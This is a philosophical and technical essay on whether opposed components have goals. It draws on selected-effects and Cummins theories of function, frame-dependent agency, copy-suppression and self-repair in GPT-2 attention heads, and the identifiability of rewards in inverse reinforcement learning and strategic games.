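Some biologists object to saying that genes have aims. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained that genes do not "want" anything, since evolution is just a change in the frequencies of genetic variants. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, defend such talk when a mathematical model supports it. They point out that treating the whole organism as an agent is also difficult, because it assumes that all the parts work towards the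 same end, which is not true of genes in conflict.

Their example of the X chromosome shows why the model is necessary, since knowing the direction of selection isn't enough to predict what evolves. In one of Patten's models, genes that benefit males could spread more easily on the X, given certain assumptions about how males make up for having only one. One might expect the X to accumulate genes that benefit females instead, because it spends two-thirds of its time in them.

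### What the generator was kept for

Two processes selected the generator, for different effects. Training adjusted its parameters in whatever direction raised the score the discriminator gave its pictures. Training didn't produce many generators and keep the best, but the parameters have their values because the changes raised the score, which satisfies Wright's formula, if not Millikan's stricter one. The engineers chose the design, decided when to stop training and kept the result because the pictures looked good.

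Suppose the engineers in the three-picture example save several copies of the generator while training it against the frozen discriminator. Training favours the copy that produces only A. The engineers keep the copy that matches the photographs, although its loss is higher, and delete the rest. Training made the adjustments that shaped this copy because they raised its score, but the engineers kept it because it makes good pictures.

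So the selected-effects theory can support both of Tyre's readings, as long as each is about a different process. It also makes sense of "good images" as the generator's purpose without placing half of that purpose in the discriminator. The discriminator's learning is a Normal condition for the training that engineers use to get good images. When they freeze the discriminator, the training rule is in the wrong surroundings but not defective, like a healthy lung under water. The resulting collapsed generator is defective, because it can't do what engineers keep such networks for. It could acquire a new function, as in Panama. A company that needed endless copies of A might adopt it and find that it worked perfectly.

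This theory doesn't help predict the collapse. If you knew only that engineers had kept earlier generators because they made good pictures, you would expect good pictures from this one, and you would be wrong once the engineers froze the discriminator. The theory is better suited to judging whether a component has failed than to predicting what it will do next.

### Whether the view gives us evolution's aims

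Tyre's main worry about the good-images reading was that, by the same logic, our own true values would be those of evolution. That worry seems to apply fully here, because this theory appeals directly to natural selection.

Dennett accepts much of this. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule. The robot has to make its own plans because its owner is unconscious. It may take on projects lasting a century, and another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett thinks our relationship to our genes is roughly like the robot's relationship to the sleeper. Preserving them is the original reason we exist, but we can learn to ignore it and choose other ends.

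Defenders of the theory can reply that it assigns functions to traits, and that these functions are usually more specific than spreading genes. Every trait that natural selection favours helps genes spread, so that effect can't distinguish a heart's function from a kidney's. The function of a parent's affection is presumably to get children looked after, which most parents would endorse. But the function of sexual desire surely includes reproduction, so on this theory contraception prevents the desire from fulfilling its function.

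At that point the best reply is that a function isn't a want. Nobody has a duty to let their traits perform their functions, and people who use contraception know what they want. This seems right, but it means that a list of what people's traits are for doesn't answer Tyre's other question, about what people value.

Millikan's idea of derived functions gets closer to an answer. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If it sits on a tartan rug, the pattern on its skin has the derived function of matching tartan, even though none of its ancestors ever encountered tartan. Similarly, a brain mechanism with the function of forming useful aims could give a derived function to an evolutionarily new aim, such as finishing a novel. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff uses derived functions to answer critics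 who say that the theory can't assign functions to anything that first appears during an individual's life. The derived function still depends, though, on what the mechanism was selected for.

### A creature with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Its heart beats just as Davidson's did, but neither that heart nor any ancestor of it was selected, so on the selected-effects theory pumping isn't its function. If goals also depend on selection, Swampman doesn't want water when it reaches for a glass.

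Millikan accepts the result about functions. She was proposing a theoretical definition, much as a chemist might define gold, so she doesn't think our reactions to a creature formed by chance are strong evidence against it. Neander wanted to capture an existing concept, but it was the one biologists use, and biologists don't study animals without ancestors. These replies are fairly convincing for hearts but much less so for thirst, since Swampman would drink, complain if someone took the glass away, and go looking for another.

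Swampman might soon acquire functions. Fred Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire meanings of its own through learning, though not at the moment of its creation, and Swampman will start learning at once. Others take the case as a reason to drop the requirement of a history. *Rethinking Functions* defends an account on which a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Swampman's heart would then have a function immediately, but the account assumes that the organism already has goals, so we can't use it to determine which goals an opposed component has.

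The objection has little force for a generator. If a disk error happened to write the exact parameters of a trained generator, the resulting network would make faces as well as the original. But it seems acceptable to say that the network has no purpose until someone finds it and decides to keep it.

### When the history supports more than one answer

Many animals, from fish to people, have specialised machinery for detecting patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, in nature, such a pattern usually means another animal is facing you. We could say the machinery is for detecting symmetry, animals that are looking your way, or predators. It presumably helped these animals' ancestors by doing all three at once. Dennett concludes that no fact makes one description the right one.

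Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property deals with some such cases. If a sieve lets through only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. By this standard, training selects a generator's parameters for their effect on the score, even when the pictures also improve.

The distinction doesn't help when one effect is the means to another, as detecting symmetry is a means to detecting predators. In such cases, though, we may not have to choose between the effects. A heart circulates blood by contracting, and both are its functions. Similarly, engineers get good pictures by training a generator to fool a discriminator. If they freeze the discriminator, training still raises the score it gives the pictures, but raising the score is no longer a means to better pictures.

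The history itself is also uncertain. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* calls the kinship theory the most prominent of several explanations. *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting* offers a rival explanation, that selection favours imprinting because it helps the traits of mothers and their young fit together. If that were the true history of *Igf2r*, the silence of the father's copy would have had a cooperative purpose, and the mice would look the same today. In this case there probably is a fact about what happened, even if nobody can recover it.

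Experiments can help narrow down what a part was selected for. The receptor that *Igf2r* makes does more than bind IGF2, so its effect on growth might have been incidental. *Maternal transmission of an Igf2r domain 11* describes mice with a mutation that affects the receptor's binding of IGF2. Those that inherited it from their mothers grew too large, and some died. This shows that binding IGF2 matters to survival now, which is good though indirect evidence that selection kept the receptor partly for that function.

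It is also hard to say when a function becomes fixed. Dretske held that an animal's internal states acquire definite functions while it is learning. Fodor asked what marks the end of the learning period, and for an animal any such line looks arbitrary. A generator's training does end at a definite point, when the engineer stops it, but she can always resume it with different photographs and use the result for something else.

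## The view that the answer depends on where the boundary is drawn

Suppose the engineer loses interest in faces and instead wants a program that recognises forged photographs, so she plans to keep the discriminator and throw the generator away. The generator now supplies forgeries for the discriminator to train on. Both networks train exactly as before, but the generator seems to have a different job.

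Cummins (1975) gets this result in *Functional Analysis* by defining a part's function as whatever it can do that helps explain some capacity of a larger system containing it. The generator's function is to produce faces if we are explaining how the networks make them, and to provide practice if we are explaining how the engineer gets a good detector. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line that makes several products, where exercising a particular skill may be a worker's function in making one product but irrelevant to another. On this definition, hearts function as pumps because we usually want to explain how the body transports food and oxygen. Cummins says it wouldn't be odd to call the heart a noise-maker if the sound of its beat helped explain something psychological.

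On the selected-effects theory, a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins thought it explains how the containing system manages to do something. His definition handles malfunction badly, because a part must be capable of doing something for that to be its function. A generator that has collapsed to a single picture therefore no longer has the function of producing varied faces, so it can't be said to have failed at it. There may be no need to choose between the two theories. Millikan, whose own theory is historical, thinks it is pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and more important to ask how clear and useful each notion is (*Biofunctions*, 2002).

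A function isn't a goal, but some researchers who study agents have reached a similar conclusion about goals.

### What an observer has to decide first

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these properties without making a prior commitment, and they call the set of these commitments a reference frame.

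Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of where to draw an agent's boundary. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. A learning program that uses a neural network raises the same problem. One could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.

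To be the source of its actions, a system has to do more than be moved by outside forces. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues apply the condition using Kenton and colleagues' test, and its result depends on which variables the model contains.

Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such cases, the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Adaptation has a similar problem. A program that links each situation to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the links does.

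Abel and colleagues argue informally, without defining a frame mathematically or proving that agency depends on one. They also call the commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. The disagreement about adaptation is mostly about what "adaptive" means, and two people who agree on that will agree about the program, just as people who agree on a minimum height will agree about who is tall. Boundaries cause a deeper problem, because people can agree on the meaning of every word and still give different answers if only one of them includes the stick. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries may seem different for this reason, though they don't want their argument to rest on boundaries alone. For an opposed pair, the boundary is probably the most important commitment.

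### A thermometer in three models

Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method for discovering agents is relative in this way. Their example has a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. The algorithm's labels depend on which of these the modeller includes.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
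| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three results are reasonable. We can say that the designer chose a blueprint to get correct readings, that someone chose to make this thermometer to get correct readings, or that the designer chose the blueprint to get this thermometer.

However, the models aren't equally informative. If a modeller leaves out the real utility, the algorithm labels the variables that directly cause it as utilities, and if the real decision is missing, it labels the variables directly affected by that decision as decisions. Some of the relativity therefore comes from omitted variables, and someone who thought the designer valued thermometers for their own sake could correct the mistake by adding one. But there is always another variable to add. The designer presumably wants correct readings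 for some further reason, such as selling thermometers, and in a model that included sales, the readings might be only a means.

### Every goal that fits

Instead of looking for the one correct goal, some researchers ask which goals a system's behaviour is consistent with. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of its surroundings.) An observer interprets each internal state as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities about the surroundings, and proposes a goal. The interpretation is consistent if it passes two checks:

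- When an input arrives, the beliefs change as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, requires.
- The machine's output is always the best action for the proposed goal, given those beliefs.

One of their machines stores a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. This rule looks meaningless until one reads the number as the probability of a hidden condition in a decision problem from the 1970s. The number changes exactly as that probability should, and the best action changes at 0.1188.

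Biehl and Virgo require only that the attribution fit how the machine works, whereas Dennett asks whether it improves predictions. The machine can reason well even if the beliefs attributed to it are false of its real surroundings.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, apply the idea to behaviour alone. They consider every combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings that would make a system's behaviour the best possible. There are usually many, which they regard as a strength of the approach. They also show that every system has at least one such combination, and that for any system that doesn't act at random, at least one makes its behaviour the only best option. To prove the second result, they imagine surroundings in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. They doubt such an attribution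 would ever be useful, but they don't yet have a way to say which attributions are better.

A related theorem has the same weakness. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as information arrives. The beliefs may be trivial, and the observer supplies them.

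The consistency approach doesn't tell anyone where to draw the boundary. Biehl and Virgo assume that somebody has already picked out the machine.

### A heater and a cooler in one cabinet

Suppose a cabinet contains a heater and a cooler. When the room is at T degrees, the heater supplies 2(25 − T) units of heat and the cooler removes 2(T − 15) units. Each unit changes the room's temperature by one degree. If it is 20 degrees outside, the room settles at 20, where the heater adds 10 units and the cooler removes 10.

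Draw the boundary around the heater, and it behaves exactly like an agent that wants the room at 25 degrees but dislikes using heat. If h is the heat it supplies, it minimises (25 − T)² + h²/2, taking the weather and the cooler's output as given. Draw the boundary around the cabinet, and the net heat is

n = 2(25 − T) − 2(T − 15) = 4(20 − T)

This is exactly how an agent would behave if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and minimised (20 − T)² + n²/4. Both descriptions stay correct when the weather changes. If it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 18, the heater supplies 14 units and the cooler removes 6, which fits both formulas. So we can't say what temperature the device wants without specifying whether "the device" means the heater or the cabinet.

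Even with the boundary fixed, more than one attribution can fit the heater's behavior. It would behave the same way if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed that its thermometer read five degrees too high. The consistency approach includes both attributions on the list.

If we unplug the heater on a day when it is 20 degrees outside, the room cools by only 3.3 degrees. Losing the heater's 10 units would have cooled it by 10 degrees if the cooler had kept removing 10 units, but the cooler now removes only 3.3. The cooler followed the same rule throughout, and it had been working against the heater until we unplugged it. Someone who compared the room before and after might think that the cooler had begun to compensate for the loss of the heater.

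### An attention head that opposes the right answer

Language models contain parts that oppose each other in much the same way. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. A language model scores every possible next word, and its attention heads use information from earlier words that can raise or lower these scores. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, L10H7, in *Copy Suppression*.

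Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Attention head L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. They also analysed the head's weights under simplified conditions. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the word the model was predicting. For 84.70%, the word it attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

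Earlier researchers had found L10H7 in a narrower task. The model is given a sentence that mentions John and Mary and stops just as Mary is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy "John" into the answer. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, lower the score for "John", though not by enough to change the answer. L10H7 improves the model's predictions over ordinary text, but anyone who saw only these sentences would conclude that it works against the right answer. In Cummins's terms, suppressing copies is its function relative to predicting text in general, but not relative to completing sentences about John and Mary.

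L10H7 also stands out among the heads for reducing the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether heads like this form to reduce overconfidence or to correct naive copying. If they form to correct copying, the effect on confidence would be incidental. Under Cummins's definition, both can be functions of the head, relative to different capacities, but the definition doesn't settle which one explains why the head is there.

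### What removing a part can hide

When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues disabled the three name movers and found that L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the repair. These heads had less to suppress, so they lowered the score for "John" less. The model also has backup heads, which copy names too. They normally attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so their attention to it rises when the name movers are disabled.

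Comparing a model with and without a part can't distinguish an opponent that relaxes from a reserve that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied a part's signal by degrees. They gave four larger models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They set the signal from these neurons to a dose λ, which was 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal didn't favour either verdict, and −1 when it favoured the opposite verdict. Then they measured how much small units further along, such as other neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For most of these units, the contribution was close to a straight line:

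E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the dose is zero, and γ is how strongly it responds to the dose. If γ is negative, the unit opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. The cooler follows the same kind of rule. If we fix the heater's output at h units with 20 degrees outside, the cooler changes the room's temperature by −3.3 − 0.67h degrees.

Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the units' contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. If the units were a reserve that switched on only when the signal became weak enough, their contributions would have stayed flat until then. When Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary, seven of the ten heads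 they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. The evidence supports this well for the units that fit the line, but the four larger models did only one task, with a one-word answer. They also selected the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports the idea. Researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information from the model Pythia-410M, one at a time, and copy suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth. But cutting only the direct connections from these heads to selected backup heads didn't produce the same response. A backup head may therefore be reacting to more than the loss of an input it had been opposing.

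Removing a backup part on its own can also make it look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether researchers could find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the name movers first and ranking heads by how much their importance grew raised this to 94%. How important a backup head appears therefore depends on whether the name movers are still in place.

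Cummins made a similar argument against philosophers who said a part's function is something the body couldn't do without that part. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, but a healthy person can lose it and still have clean blood because the right kidney keeps working.

### Whether some boundaries are better than others

Even if goals depend on where the boundary is drawn, some boundaries may be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though they leave this for future research. L10H7 shows how such a rule could work. "It opposes the right name" predicts what the head does in one kind of sentence, while "it suppresses copied words" also predicts what it does with repeated sequences of random words, where it had the strongest suppressing effect of any head in the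 model. The second description is better because it covers a wider range of text.

A good boundary should also make behaviour easier to describe. Orseau and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, define an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. To predict the room's temperature in any weather, we need two numbers if we treat the cabinet as one agent (20 and 4), but four if we treat the heater and cooler as separate agents (25 and 2, 15 and 2). Adding the neighbour's doorbell to the cabinet would only make the description longer.

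But the ranking changes with what we want to predict. Treating the cabinet as one agent won't help us estimate the electricity bill, because at 20 degrees the net heat is zero while both machines are running hard. It also won't help us predict what happens if someone unplugs the heater. We can predict both with the two-agent description, and we can get the one-agent description from it by subtraction. We can't recover the two-agent description from the one-agent description, because a heater aiming for 30 degrees and a cooler aiming for 10 would produce the same net heat.

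Description length has other problems as a test of agency. Kenton and colleagues point out that some behaviour, such as a single choice between left and right, is too simple for its description to be shortened. They add that a measure based only on what a system actually does may count the rock that blocks a pipe in their example as an agent.

Cummins himself limits relativism by how much a division explains. Dividing a system into parts is most useful when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains much of what the system can do. It explains little to say that the circulatory system makes a noise because each part makes a noise. By this standard, the division into generator and discriminator is a good one, since neither network could learn to make faces from the photographs alone, and the connection between them explains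 how the pair learns to.

These replies rule out many boundaries but leave at least two for Tyre's generator. One contains the generator and its training rule, and the other also includes the discriminator and the photographs. The smaller system's goal is a high score and the larger system's goal is a match with the photographs, and the two goals are compatible because they belong to different systems. The choice of boundary doesn't change what the networks do. It matters more when people use a goal to decide what to protect, because the boundary that gives the best predictions may not be the one around whatever has interests worth protecting.

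## Whether behaviour can reveal a component's goal

An engineer can find out what quantity a generator's training raises by reading the training program, but people who study mice, markets or each other have no such program. An outsider watching a company's pricing software sees only the prices, which also depend on what its rivals charge. All four views rely on facts about how components behave, so it matters how much an observer can establish from behaviour alone.

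Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an objective from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward, while the inverse problem is to find which rewards would make a given policy a good one. The objective is identifiable if only one fits the observations, ignoring differences that don't matter. Objectives are rarely identifiable, even for a single agent whose surroundings don't react to it.

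### A single agent

A mouse that walks to the cheese may want cheese, or it may be indifferent to everything, since a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Some other ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding ten to each doesn't change how the mouse ranks outcomes.

Potential shaping is a less obvious problem, because two rewards that differ only by it can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. For example, two people might walk home past a fenced park with one gate. Both want to get home equally, but the second also gains a point each time she enters the park and loses one each time she leaves. These points cancel out over each visit, so she has no reason to take a different route from the first, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. If a hole appears in the fence and she loses no point by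 leaving through it, she will start going in through the gate and out through the hole repeatedly to collect points.

Shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. That result dates from 1999, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends it to other changes to the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an agent chooses partly at random, in surroundings whose rules stay the same, its behaviour fixes the reward except for shaping and for changes to it in situations that never arise. Watching the agent at several tasks can narrow the possibilities further, as the hole in the fence did.

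### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows how it goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly still has to split it into these two parts, and any reward will fit with a suitable planner. For example, someone who always loses at chess to a six-year-old niece may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

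Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and found that some silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person has no preferences, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless. In another, the person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do. In a third, they get a punishment for it and always pick the worst option. Each of these adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain anyway. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity, so "wants to lose and plays well" is about as simple as "wants to win and plays badly".

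The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and all their results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. Even so, the problem is worse than shaping, because watching the person in more situations may not help. The observer needs some assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as sensible behaviour, and can't get all of them from observation. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

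The same argument applies to a generator. A generator whose scores keep rising might be trying to lower them and failing every time, and the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues has trouble with this case too. Reading the training program doesn't strictly rule out this possibility, since the program only shows which way the parameters move. But few would object to assuming that a network that steadily raises its score is aiming for a high one. The assumption is less safe for people, who do fail repeatedly at things they care about.

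### Mistaking the opponent's payoffs for the component's

An opponent makes a component's goal even harder to infer, because the component's behaviour can reflect the opponent's objective more than its own. Suppose a row player picks Top or Bottom at the same time as a column player picks Left or Right. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
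| Bottom | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player would always want to switch. At equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other player's two options equally good. If the row player plays Top with probability p, the column player expects 3(1 − p) from Left and p from Right. These are equal when p is 3/4, so the row player plays Top three-quarters of the time. By the same reasoning, the column player plays Left half the time.

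The row player chooses Top three times out of four solely because the column player's payoffs are 1 and 3. The row player gains exactly as much from Top against Left as from Bottom against Right, but someone who saw its choices might wrongly conclude that it prefers Top.

If the row player's payoff for Top and Left rises from 1 to 4, the row player still has to play Top 3/4 of the time to keep the column player indifferent, because the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The column player's behaviour changes instead. If it plays Left with probability q, the row player expects 4q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom. These are equal when q is 1/5, so the probability of Left falls from 1/2 to 1/5. The column player's behaviour is therefore better evidence of the row player's goal than the row player's own behaviour.

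### Opponents or partners

In the original game, the column player's even split shows that choosing correctly is worth as much to the row player against Left as against Right, but not which choice is correct. Suppose the row player's payoffs of 1 were instead at Top-Right and Bottom-Left, so that both players did well in the same two boxes. Playing Top 3/4 of the time and Left half the time would still be an equilibrium. The new game also has better equilibria, in which the players settle on one of the two good boxes, but partners who hadn't found them would behave exactly as the opponents in the original game do.

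Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) make a similar point in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In their version, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare.

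Suppose an observer sees them both hunting stag. This establishes only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. What each would get if the other hunted hare could be anything at all. Freihaut and Ramponi give two invented sets of payoffs that fit the observation:

- In one, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears.
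- In the other, both hunting hare costs each of them 10, and it becomes an equilibrium for them to hunt different animals. A game about doing the same thing has become partly a game about avoiding it.

An observer who advised the hunters using the wrong payoffs could do them serious harm. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game where a policy that is an equilibrium under the inferred payoffs leaves a player far short of what it could get, and the shortfall grows with the effective length of the game.

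### What mistakes give away

A perfect player never shows how much better one option is than another, so players who make mistakes in a regular way can be more informative. The usual model of such mistakes is the softmax response, the rule that MacDermott and colleagues also used to model a goal-seeker:

probability of choosing b = exp(η × u(b)) / sum of exp(η × u(b′)) over all available actions b′

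Here u(b) is the average payoff of action b against the opponent's current policy, and η, which corresponds to their β, measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. An agent that maximises its payoff plus a bonus for being unpredictable behaves exactly this way. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy, so researchers call games between such agents entropy-regularised.

If both players in the original game respond like this with η = 1, the row player plays Top 58% of the time. Raising its payoff for Top and Left to 4 increases this to 79%. Its behaviour now reflects its own payoffs, but only their average over the column player's choices. Given η, we can infer from the 58% that Top is worth 0.33 more than Bottom against a column player who plays Left 66% of the time. A player who preferred Top by 0.33 whatever the column player did would behave the same way. So would a partner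 of the column player who lost 1 by choosing Top over Bottom against Left and gained about 2.9 by doing so against Right. A single noisy equilibrium therefore isn't always enough to distinguish opponents from partners either.

Freihaut and Ramponi got further with the hunters by assuming that their payoffs were symmetrical. One hunter, with η at 0.5, hunts stag 78% of the time, and the other, with η at 1, does so 89% of the time. These rates give two equations with two unknowns. Solving them shows that stag beats hare by about 3 when the other hunter goes for stag, and hare beats stag by about 1 when the other goes for hare. This rules out both invented games but doesn't determine all four payoffs. The method worked only because one hunter was noisier than the other. With equal η, they would have behaved identically and the two equations would have been the same.

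In general, a player has too many payoffs for its behaviour to determine them all. A player with ten actions, facing an opponent with ten, has 100 payoffs, but its policy consists of only ten probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that, without further assumptions, behaviour can at best identify the average payoff of each action against the opponent's policy, up to a constant.

If the payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on the player's own action and the other on the opponent's, observations from two suitable games can identify the payoff up to a constant. If the game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, a single equilibrium is enough, according to the earlier version of the paper. The zero-sum condition isn't sufficient without the two-part payoff.

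Payoffs that split into a separate part for each player leave out much of what makes opposed components puzzling. Suppose two archers shoot at separate targets and the loser pays the winner the difference in points. This is a zero-sum game with payoffs of the required kind, but each archer should shoot as well as possible whatever the other does. In a game with many stages, an opponent could still matter by changing which situations come up. The generator's payoff for a picture, however, depends on the score the discriminator gives that picture, so it doesn't split into a part for each network.

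### Assuming that the players are opposed

Knowing that a game is zero-sum makes it easier to infer payoffs from behaviour, because the two players' payoffs are the same numbers with opposite signs. Anything we learn about the column player's payoffs from its behaviour also tells us about the row player's payoffs.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recovers payoffs from players' behaviour in entropy-regularised zero-sum games. The method assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour at equilibrium gives m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the method can uniquely determine at most 18 weights. The weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise, the method estimates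 the whole set of weights that fit.

Liao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows η. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the case where the observer doesn't. Careful players with little at stake behave like careless players with a lot at stake, so doubling every payoff and halving η doesn't change their behaviour. Virk and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights by assumption. They can then recover both the weights and η if there are enough independent equations and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. If the assumed size is wrong, the relative weights are still correct. In a simulated game with 20 actions for each player, getting the size wrong by a factor of up to ten had little effect on the relative weights.

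Both methods work only if the players have reached equilibrium. They also assume that the players are opposed, so they cannot test whether this is true.

### Changing the opponent

A prosecutor who drops weak cases may care about the innocent, or may just expect to lose. Watching her for twenty years against the same excellent defence lawyers might not show which reason she has, because either would lead her to drop those cases. A month against bad lawyers could show it, because she could then expect to win some weak cases.

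An example with the softmax formula shows why. A leader has two actions and announces how often it will play each. A follower then picks one of its own two actions according to the formula, with η = 1. If the leader plays its first action, follower A gets 2 more from its own first action than from its second. If the leader plays its second action, follower A gets 2 less. Follower B has the opposite payoffs, and follower C gets the same payoff from both of its actions. The table shows how often each follower picks its first action.

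| How often the leader plays its first action | Follower A | Follower B | Follower C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 100% | 88% | 12% | 50% |

When the leader plays each of its two actions half the time, follower A's gains and losses cancel out, so it looks indifferent. Follower B, which has the opposite preference in every case, looks indifferent for the same reason. If the leader always plays its first action instead, A, B and a follower that really is indifferent are easy to tell apart.

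Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that for any fixed mix of actions the leader plays, there are two followers with opposite payoffs who both respond by choosing 50/50, so no number of observations can distinguish them. Suppose a leader has only ever played 50/50 and now wants the follower to pick the follower's first action. The leader should always play its own first action against follower A and its own second action against follower B. The right choice succeeds 88% of the time and the wrong one 12%, but the leader has to guess which follower it faces.

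A fixed policy can still distinguish some pairs of followers. A leader who always played 60/40 would eventually tell A from B, but slowly, because one round against a leader who always plays its first action gives on average about 19 times as much evidence as one round against the 60/40 leader. The choice of leader policy can therefore matter much more than the number of rounds observed.

Bergerault and colleagues turned this into a method. The leader first tries a range of policies. It then repeatedly estimates the follower's payoffs from all the responses so far, works out which policy would make the next response most informative, and plays that policy. They judge the result by how much worse the leader does when it plans with the estimated payoffs instead of the true ones. This is less demanding than recovering the payoffs exactly, because errors that don't affect the leader's plans don't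 count.

The loss shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/2), where K is the number of observations after the warm-up, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof requires a warm-up whose number of rounds grows exponentially with η and with the size of the payoffs, presumably because a follower that rarely makes mistakes gives little evidence of what its second choice is worth. They note that the method can run with a shorter warm-up, or none, in practice.

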